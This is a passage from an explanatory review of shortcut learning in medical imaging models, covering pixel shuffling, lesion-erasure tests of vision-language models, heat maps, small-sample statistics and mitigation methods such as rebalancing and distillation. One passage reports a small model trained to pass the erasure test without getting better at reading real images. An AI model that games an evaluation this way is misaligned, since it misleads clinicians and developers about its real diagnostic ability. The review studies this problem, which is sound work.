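Other methods need less computation because they analyse a trained model's features without retraining it, but they often disagree. *SHORTKIT-ML* compares 13 of them. Three gave false positives on every artificial dataset that contained no cue, and requiring seven of 12 methods to agree removed these errors. On real chest X-rays, simple classifiers trained on the features could identify sex but not race, although several other methods flagged race. A developer who relied on those classifiers alone would wrongly conclude that the features held no information about race. Even when the methods agree, a developer needs something like Brown's test to find out whether the model uses the information.

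### Estimating accuracy at another hospital

The usual check for shortcuts is to test the model at a second hospital, but many developers have no outside data. Ong Ly and colleagues estimate how the model would perform there using only the original dataset. They assume that real signs of disease lie in the arrangement of the data, such as the shape of a shadow, and that differences between scanners also affect the overall mix of bright and dark pixels.

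They first train and test a model in the usual way. Then they randomly rearrange the pixels within every image and train a second model on the result. For heart tracings they shuffle the measurements over time, and for discharge notes the words and the letters within them. An expert can no longer read the shuffled data, so the researchers attribute any accuracy above chance to shortcuts and subtract it:

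estimated outside AUROC = normal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

For the Boston X-rays, this gives 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 using the unrounded values. The model's actual AUROC on Stanford's X-rays was 0.73.

| Training data | Normal | Shuffled | Estimated | Observed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Stanford X-rays | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
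| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for scarring lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across the 13 datasets, the normal test overestimated outside performance by 0.20 on average, while the corrected figure was too low by 0.04. Some individual estimates were much further off. For the model trained on Stanford's X-rays, the uncorrected score was closer to outside performance. For heart tracings, the corrected estimate was 0.18 too low, possibly because the method subtracted real evidence. Shuffling leaves the voltages in the data, and these are often larger in people with a thickened heart muscle, one of the two conditions in that test. The model trained on shuffled tracings still scored 0.60 on shuffled tracings from elsewhere,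 whereas most models trained on shuffled data fell to about 0.5.

Shuffling can also underestimate a model's reliance on shortcuts. It destroys the shape of a chest drain or a left-right marker, so the method doesn't subtract the accuracy that the model gains from recognizing them. The result is a single figure, usually averaged over several common findings, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on shortcuts for a particular rare disease.

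### Erasing the lesion

The methods so far look for a false cue. Researchers can also remove the real sign of disease and check whether the diagnosis changes. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, did this in November 2026 with colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. They had 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined and 288 without one, and they showed the models up to four kinds of image with the same type of yes-or-no question:

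- In the erased image, software filled in the lesion to match the surrounding tissue.
- In the control image, the same software filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone.
- The lesion-free images were unedited.
- The blank image was plain grey.

The main measure is the share of images with the lesion erased on which the model stops reporting the finding, minus the same share for control images. It is 1 for a model that responds perfectly to the lesion and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. It is also 0 for a model that outputs "absent" whenever it detects editing, because the control images are edited too.

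| Model | Correct when lesion present | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on lesion-free images | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
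| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The models were almost equally accurate when the lesion was present, but differed by about 20 points in how often they still reported it after it was erased. None reported a finding on a blank image, so the question alone can't explain their answers. A test that only withholds the image would have missed the problem.

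Some of these answers were probably right, because about half the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and another one may have remained. When the question named the finding, the models still reported it on 37.7% to 53.5% of the erased images. The software also left some lesions partly visible. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images were edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they judged clear, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Incomplete erasure therefore doesn't fully explain the models' errors, though only one specialist judged each type of image.

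Traces of editing could also affect the results. A classifier trained to find them distinguished control images from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.826. The control makes it unlikely that general traces explain the results, but an edit at the lesion may affect a model differently from an edit elsewhere.

A model can also learn to pass the test without getting better at reading real images. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and scored 0.758 on the main measure. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, each with one frame showing a polyp and one without. On these pairs it scored 0.243 on the equivalent measure, the same as its base model and well below Gemini 4 Argon's 0.466.

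Erasure suits only lesions that someone can outline, so the researchers left out 623 diffuse findings on chest X-rays. Filling in the outlined area may also fail to remove a collapsed lung. If a model keeps its answer after the erasure, the test doesn't identify the cue it used, which could be the surrounding organ, an instrument or a remnant of the lesion.

### Heat maps

A heat map shows where in an image the model found its evidence, so it can expose a local cue such as a ruler. But it doesn't show what the evidence was, so a bright patch over the lung could reflect a tumour or the scanner's contrast. Zhang and colleagues add that heat maps need a trained model, so they can't check a dataset before training. According to *SHORTKIT-ML*, such methods also work less well when a cue is spread over the image or varies in appearance and position, as heart monitor wires do. Heat maps are therefore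 most useful for suggesting cues that researchers can then remove.

### What ten cases can show

If a model finds eight of ten patients with a rare disease, its measured recall is 80%. Its true recall could still be anywhere from poor to excellent, as these exact 95% intervals show:

| Cases found | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
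| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76% to 84% |

Even a perfect score on ten patients leaves a good deal of doubt about a model's recall. A model with a true recall of 69% would find all ten about 2.5% of the time, because 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025.

Having so few cases causes a different problem for each detection method. In their audit of intensive care data, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients where necessary, so a rare group can disappear before the analysis starts. In Brown's test, if five of the ten patients are old and five are young, one more missed case lowers recall for that patient's age group by 20 percentage points. *SHORTKIT-ML* marks its results as unreliable when the smaller demographic group within a diagnosis has fewer than 20 cases. In its Boston sample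 of about 1,500 X-rays, the comparison by race fell below that limit for all five diagnoses, including pleural effusion.

The external-accuracy estimate subtracts one uncertain score from another. With ten patients who have the disease and 990 who don't, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.17 by a standard approximation, even before the subtraction. In the lung-sound result, the interval around the observed 0.60 runs from 0.38 to 0.81, so its closeness to the estimate of 0.57 could be misleading.

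Edits help because each patient serves as their own comparison, but an edit must still change at least six of the ten answers, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level (2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3.1%). If specialists accepted edits at the rate in Gurram's study, only five or six of the ten would be usable. Heat maps for ten patients may suggest a cue but can't show how often the model uses it.

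Like micro-F1, the main erasure score can miss a model's failure on one condition. The first stage of MedScope-4B's training included only four images of collapsed lungs. When Gurram and colleagues later tested the model on 100 new patients with a collapsed lung, it missed all 100. They added X-rays from 150 patients with the condition and 150 without to the training data, and the new version found 53 of the 100. Its score on the main erasure test barely changed, from 0.758 to 0.740. The shortage of training images may not be the only cause of the original failure, since versions from earlier in the original training had found 40% of the collapsed lungs in a smaller set of sharper images.

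Developers would have to report results by disease frequency to reveal such failures. They would need to state the number of training and test cases for each disease, and set the frequency groups before seeing the results. They should also distinguish a disease's frequency in the training data from its frequency in the population. About 60 test cases are enough to measure a recall of 80% to within ten points, but comparing recalls of 50% and 60% in two separate groups takes nearly 400 cases in each.

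No single hospital has that many patients with most rare diseases, so developers have to pool diseases. Pooled cases carry less information than their number suggests, because patients with the same disease tend to be easy or hard for the same reasons. With *n* cases in total, *m* cases per disease and a similarity *ρ* between 0 and 1, the effective number of cases is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

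Fifty diseases with ten cases each make 500 cases, but if *ρ* is 0.3, they are equivalent to about 135 independent cases. That is enough to measure average performance on rare diseases to within eight or nine percentage points, but ten cases are too few to measure performance on any one disease precisely. To test for a shortcut as well, developers would have to divide each group into cases with and without the cue.

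### Which tests to combine

Each kind of shortcut needs its own combination of tests:

| Kind of shortcut | Tests to combine | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, scanner or year | Dataset audit, then a test where the cue's link with the disease is different | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| Contrast, sharpness or brightness | Shuffling, and detectors trained on an artificial version of the property | Whether the property also reflects the disease |
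| Drain, ruler or side marker | Heat maps to suggest the object, then edits that add or remove it, with a control edit | Effects of the editing itself |
| Age, sex or race | Dataset audit, then Brown's test | Shortcuts in small subgroups |
| Surroundings that suggest a lesion | Erasure with a control edit, then unedited images with and without the lesion | Diffuse findings |
| Wording of exam questions | Partial-input tests and matched edits, as in MedQA-MM | Cues that work only together with the image |

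Testing the model at another hospital is useful for most of these, but, as DeGrave's group warned, it exposes only cues that fail there. For a rare disease, developers can first test whether the model uses a cue on common diseases, where they have enough cases, and then edit the few rare cases one by one. Testing on common diseases isn't enough, because a model that ignores drains when it diagnoses them could still rely on drains for a rare disease.

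If every case of a rare disease comes from one clinic that supplied no other images, none of these combinations can show whether the model has learned to recognise the disease or the clinic. Listing the source of every case would reveal the risk, but only testing the model on patients with the disease from elsewhere could show which it had learned.

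## How shortcuts are prevented, and whether rare conditions gain

To prevent shortcuts, developers can change the training data, the training objective, which part of the model they fine-tune, or how hospitals use the finished model. Several of these methods greatly reduce a model's reliance on a known cue. Their effect on the diagnosis of rare diseases is mostly unknown, because researchers have tested them almost entirely on common findings.

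### Changing the training data

Rebalancing makes the cue independent of the diagnosis. In the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, 900 collapsed lungs had a chest drain and 100 did not, while 90 of the other patients had a drain and 8,910 did not. Developers can cut each of these four groups to 90 images. Drains are then equally common in patients with and without a collapsed lung, but only 360 images remain. Alternatively, developers can keep all the images and show each collapsed lung without a drain nine times as often, and each of the 90 other patients with a drain 99 times as often. A large network may memorise the repeated images, as Sagawa's networks did when uncommon groups received extra weight.

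Developers can also remove the cue from each item, as Wang and colleagues did with exam questions for MedQA-MM. In *UniMod*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) cleaned the radiology reports they used to train a vision-language model to detect pleural effusion. They deleted every sentence containing "effusion" or "pleural fluid", because 97% of the reports' conclusions mentioned effusion. A model trained only on the remaining text still reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.909 for one trained only on the X-rays. Some of the remaining text is fair evidence, because a report describes what the radiologist saw, but a model given both the text and the X-ray can score well without learning much from the X-ray.

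ViCoR, the method that Gan and colleagues published in October 2026, leaves the items unchanged and selects those that require the image. For each training example, it calculates how the model's parameters would change with the real image, and again with an average of all the images in the dataset:

image-dependent change = change with the real image − change with the average image

If the text alone predicts the answer, the two changes are nearly the same and the difference is small. ViCoR favours examples with a large difference, especially if the text also pulls the model strongly in another direction. It then adjusts the ranking for the form of the answer and avoids near-duplicates. Gan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on the top 20% of each of three collections. These are the average scores on four outside benchmarks:

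| Model and training collection | All data | Random 20% | ViCoR's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, GEMeX-ThinkVG | 62.27 | 61.62 | 65.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, S-Chain | 62.53 | 50.40 | 63.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, CXR-CounterFact | 61.63 | 62.07 | 65.29 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, GEMeX-ThinkVG | 58.38 | 55.93 | 60.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, S-Chain | 56.84 | 52.32 | 59.08 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, CXR-CounterFact | 55.16 | 52.56 | 63.48 |

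Training on the fifth of the collection that ViCoR selected gave better results than training on the full collection every time, though once by only half a point. Models trained on the selection also depended more on the image. Swapping in the wrong image lowered the accuracy of the Qwen model trained on ViCoR's selection by 30.7 points, while the largest drop for any other training set was 21.6 points.

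On X-rays with several findings, ViCoR raised macro-F1 from 44.36 to 46.65 for one model and from 41.55 to 42.59 for the other, compared with training on all the data. These X-rays show unusual combinations of common findings. The method could still hurt performance on rare diseases, because it ranks answers lower if they name conditions outside a fixed clinical vocabulary, and because discarding 80% of a collection may remove the only cases of a disease. When Gan and colleagues kept only 5% of the data, ViCoR lost its advantage over other selection methods. They suggest that such small subsets may cover too few conditions.

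Developers can also generate the cases they lack instead of discarding cases. Chen and colleagues generated written cases of rare diseases to supply missing knowledge, but they did not test whether the model relied less on any shortcut cue.

Generated images can introduce a new shortcut, such as the difference in contrast that Zhang's detectors picked up. If a developer adds 990 generated X-rays to ten real ones of a rare disease and leaves the other classes unchanged, any trace of the generator appears in 99% of the rare disease's images and in no others. Generating the same share of images for every class would break the link between the trace and the disease, and testing only on real patients would expose the problem. Chen's written cases carry less of this risk because the same language models wrote them for many diseases, so their style is a weak clue to which disease a patient has.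 Generated images may also add little variety if the generator learned the disease from the same ten patients.

### The Tübingen comparison

RL rewards a cue that usually works, just as SFT does, so changing the training objective has to mean penalising the cue itself. The most systematic recent comparison of ways to do this comes from the University of Tübingen. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested rebalancing, several training objectives and combinations of the two on three tasks:

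- In handwritten digits, the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the cue was thin or thick writing.
- In chest X-rays from Stanford, it had to detect pleural effusion, and the cue was the patient's sex.
- In OCT scans of the eye, it had to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), and the cue was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the scanner.

In training, the cue agreed with the label in 95% of images. For effusion, 95% of the images showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. Müller and Berens tested the networks on a balanced set of images, where the cue gave no information about the label, and on an inverted set, where it disagreed with the label in 95% of images.

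Disentanglement divides the network's internal description of an image into two parts. The network must predict the disease from *z*₁ and the cue from *z*₂, and it pays a penalty if the two parts are related:

Loss = average of (disease loss, cue loss) + *λ* × dependence(*z*₁, *z*₂)

A larger *λ* makes the separation stricter. Distance correlation measures dependence by checking whether images that lie far apart in *z*₁ also lie far apart in *z*₂. MINE trains an extra network to estimate how much information the parts share, and MMD compares their distributions. Adversarial training, the approach behind DANN, keeps a single description from revealing the cue. These are the AUROCs:

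| Training | Digits, inverted | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, inverted | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
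| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MINE + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Müller and Berens conclude that rebalancing combined with distance correlation works best. Training this combination on the X-rays took three minutes, compared with two for rebalancing alone and 52 for MINE. But on effusion, the only task with a naturally occurring medical cue, the combination beat rebalancing alone by 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Its clearest lead was on the eye scans, where the cue was artificial.

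The combination removed more information about the cue than rebalancing did. A simple classifier could tell a patient's sex from the disease part of the description 85% of the time after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after the combination. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that holds less information about sex may be safer at a hospital where the link between sex and disease differs, although holding less made almost no difference on the inverted test.

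Distance correlation alone hardly helped with effusion, possibly because disease and sex are related in the training data. Accurate descriptions of the two are then bound to be related as well, so the penalty works against accuracy. Rebalancing removes this conflict, but MINE succeeded without rebalancing, so the conflict can't fully explain the result.

The benefits also depended on how often the cue and label agreed in the training images. With digits, no method helped much until agreement exceeded 85%, while at 98% the best methods gained 0.25 to 0.30. With eye scans, the gains began at around 90% agreement and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%. With effusion, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens justify their 95% setting by citing the COVID-19 data that DeGrave's group examined, where source and diagnosis almost coincided. They also acknowledge that a network prevented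 from using one cue may switch to another, as Dartmouth's did. Each of their training sets had about equal numbers of images with and without the condition, so the results don't directly show how the methods would perform on rare diseases.

### Worst-group training and specialist teachers

Worst-group training, or Group DRO, divides the images by label and cue, for example into collapsed lungs with and without a drain. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

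minimise the largest of (average loss in group 1, …, average loss in group *k*)

Just Train Twice is a variant that needs no cue labels for the training images. It trains a model once, then trains again with more weight on the images the model got wrong. For a rare disease, those images may include useful cases, but also wrongly labelled ones.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, compared both methods with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Their method works in three steps:

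1. Set aside a fifth of the training images, free of the cue and balanced between classes, and train a "specialist teacher" on them.
2. Attach a small classifier to each layer of the teacher, so that its prediction is available at every stage of processing.
3. Train the student on the remaining images, which contain the cue. Its loss is the usual one plus a penalty, at each layer, for predictions that differ from the teacher's.

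They compare predictions at every layer because different cues take effect at different depths. The network became overconfident in its earliest layers when the cue was noise added to the images, but only in later layers when the cue was a small square.

The next table shows results for collapsed lungs when the cue's link with the disease was 95%. Each figure is the difference between the share of cases found in images where the cue agrees with the label and the share found in images where it contradicts the label. A network that does not use the cue would score close to 0.

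| Training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| On images without the cue | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Standard | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| Worst-group | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.702 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.673 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.372 | 0.089 | 0.047 |

The teacher's advantage is very large, but the comparison favours it. Its student benefited from clean images that the other methods did not have, and Boland and colleagues did not tune those methods for their data. The clean images were also easy to obtain because the researchers had added the cues themselves. In real data, someone would have to find images without the cue, even when nobody has noticed what the cue is.

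Worst-group training failed in Boland's study, while rebalancing worked in Müller and Berens's, although both methods give more weight to images that contradict the cue. The number of such images may explain the difference. Boland's training set had 2,914 X-rays, of which fewer than 150 contradicted the cue, whereas Müller and Berens drew on about 100,000 X-rays and 60,000 eye scans. A rare disease would also be harder for the specialist teacher, because a fifth of Boland's set included nearly 300 collapsed lungs, whereas a fifth of a set with only ten cases of a disease would include about two.

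### Limiting what fine-tuning changes

Rebalancing requires enough images to resample. Partly for this reason, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried limiting the biased data to changing only a small part of the network. They first trained a DenseNet-121 on two large public X-ray collections, then on pneumonia cases from their own hospital in which the diagnosis had no link with age. Finally, they froze every layer except the last and trained that one to recognise heart failure, using biased data in which every patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every other patient was younger.

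On 111 patients without this link, the frozen network had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for a network that Jabbour and colleagues had fine-tuned in full. The second network's lack of earlier training on X-rays explains some of the difference, but a fully fine-tuned network with that training also performed worse than the frozen one. The method needs no information about the cue in the heart failure data, but it does need an earlier task free of the cue. When they also linked pneumonia strongly to an easily recognised artificial cue, most of the benefit disappeared.

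Retraining only the last layer is appealing for rare diseases because it fits about a thousand weights to the few available cases, instead of millions. But the frozen layers must already respond to signs of the disease. Jabbour and colleagues warn that not all diagnoses share features, and the two diagnoses they studied were a favourable pair because both can involve fluid in the lungs. They also had about 140 heart failure cases to train on.

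Developers can also keep diagnostic labels out of pretraining. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) gave each of five findings its own symbol and printed the symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. The symbols matched the findings on 90% of these marked images. The researchers trained one network on the labels and another to match each X-ray with the radiologist's report, then fine-tuned both on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols.

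The two networks did about equally well on ordinary X-rays (AUROC 0.814 and 0.804). When the symbols appeared only on images without the finding, the label-trained network scored 0.012, meaning it almost always ranked an image without the finding above one with it. The network trained on reports scored 0.648. Fine-tuning on clean images had not removed the shortcut, probably because images without symbols do not train a network to ignore them. A developer who starts from a biased base model could have the same problem, even with flawless fine-tuning data.

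Current results are more mixed. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the part of an image most similar to the network's overall summary lay within a box around the lesion. Across breast ultrasound, skin photographs and chest X-rays, it did in an average of 17% of images for a vision transformer trained on labels, and 41% for BiomedCLIP, which had learned from medical images and text before fine-tuning. For collapsed lungs, which take up little of the image, the figure rose only from 4% to 8%. ResNet-50, an older type of network, averaged 69% after training on labels alone, so the choice of network can matter more than the pretraining.

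Freezing BiomedCLIP and training only its last layer also made it less accurate than full fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 88.8% to 75.9% on breast ultrasound and from 84.3% to 74.7% on skin images, but by less than two points on chest X-rays.

Limiting the number of trainable parameters does not prevent a shortcut either. The model in *UniMod* used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.1% of all parameters. After training on X-rays and cleaned reports together, it scored 0.91 from the text alone and 0.33, worse than chance, from the image alone. The same method applied only to X-rays had reached 0.909, so neither the images nor the limited number of parameters caused the low image score. The researchers then required the model to diagnose from the image, from the text and from both. This narrowed the gap between text and image to 0.06 and raised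 the score with both inputs from 0.908 to 0.966.

### Flagging unfamiliar cases

The methods described so far can do little for a disease that is absent from the training data, unless developers can generate cases of it. Anomaly detection is another way to handle such diseases. The model flags an image as unlike any in its training data, and a doctor makes the diagnosis.

Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues developed such a system for stomach and bowel biopsies and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2024. They used 5,423 cases from the Charité hospital in Berlin and LMU Munich. The ten most common findings, including normal tissue, made up about 90% of the cases. The other 10% covered 56 diseases, many of them cancers, averaging about ten cases each. According to LMU Munich's *AI in medicine*, the model learns what normal tissue and common diseases look like and then recognises deviations. The Pathologist's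 *AI Versus GI Disease* names two techniques behind this. Self-supervised learning trains on images without diagnostic labels, and outlier exposure adds images from outside the familiar range as examples of what to flag.

Without training on any of the 56 diseases, the best model separated them from the common findings with an AUROC of 0.95 in the stomach and 0.91 in the colon. It also worked across scanners and hospitals. Cheng (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* that the model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle tissue changes. This is to be expected, because a subtle change may differ from normal tissue no more than healthy biopsies differ from each other.

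This is the most direct evidence that a method can help with uncommon diseases, but each AUROC pools many diseases, so a model could score well and still miss a few entirely. Flagging anomalies also leaves much of the work to doctors. LMU Munich quotes an estimate that AI could diagnose a quarter to a third of cases automatically, far fewer than the 90% that have common findings. Anomaly detection doesn't require anyone to identify a shortcut cue, but an unfamiliar stain or scanner can also cause false alarms.

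### Too few exceptions to learn from

Most of the other methods need someone to identify the cue, and many also need enough cases in which it is absent or misleading. The table lists these requirements with the most relevant result for uncommon conditions from the studies described so far.

| Method | What it needs | Closest result for uncommon conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing, worst-group training, disentanglement | A record of the cue for every image, and exceptions to it | None for rare diseases |
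| Removing the cue | A known cue that can be removed without damaging the evidence | None |
| ViCoR | No named cue, but a large collection to select from | Macro-F1 up by one to two points on combinations of common findings |
| Artificial cases | A description of the disease, or a generator that can depict it | Accuracy up by 7.31 points for diseases with no real cases |
| Specialist teacher | Clean images of the disease | None |
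| Partial fine-tuning | A base model that already responds to signs of the disease | Higher accuracy on rare classes of everyday photographs |
| Anomaly detection | Many examples of common findings | AUROC of 0.91 to 0.95 for 56 diseases pooled |

Datasets for rare diseases seldom include many images without the shortcut cue. If a cue appears in 95% of a disease's images, about 50 of a thousand cases will lack it. With ten cases, there is a 60% chance that all of them have the cue (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and if not, usually only one lacks it. Repeating that image or giving it more weight mostly makes the model memorise that patient. Logit adjustment, SFT on more cases and retrieval can help with rare diseases in other ways, but none of them is designed to stop a model from relying on a cue.

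Rare conditions are more likely to gain when the cue is associated with a common disease. Developers can use hundreds of cases of the common disease to teach a model not to rely on chest drains, and the absence of a drain may then no longer cause the model to miss a rare disease. Wan and colleagues found a gain of this kind in everyday photographs, but no one appears to have tested for it with a rare disease.

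When every image of a rare disease shares the same cue, for instance because all ten patients attended one clinic, reweighting those images cannot separate the disease from the clinic. Developers need images of the disease from elsewhere, or images of patients without the disease from the same clinic. Images from the same clinic are usually much easier to get, because a specialist clinic also sees patients who turn out not to have the disease.
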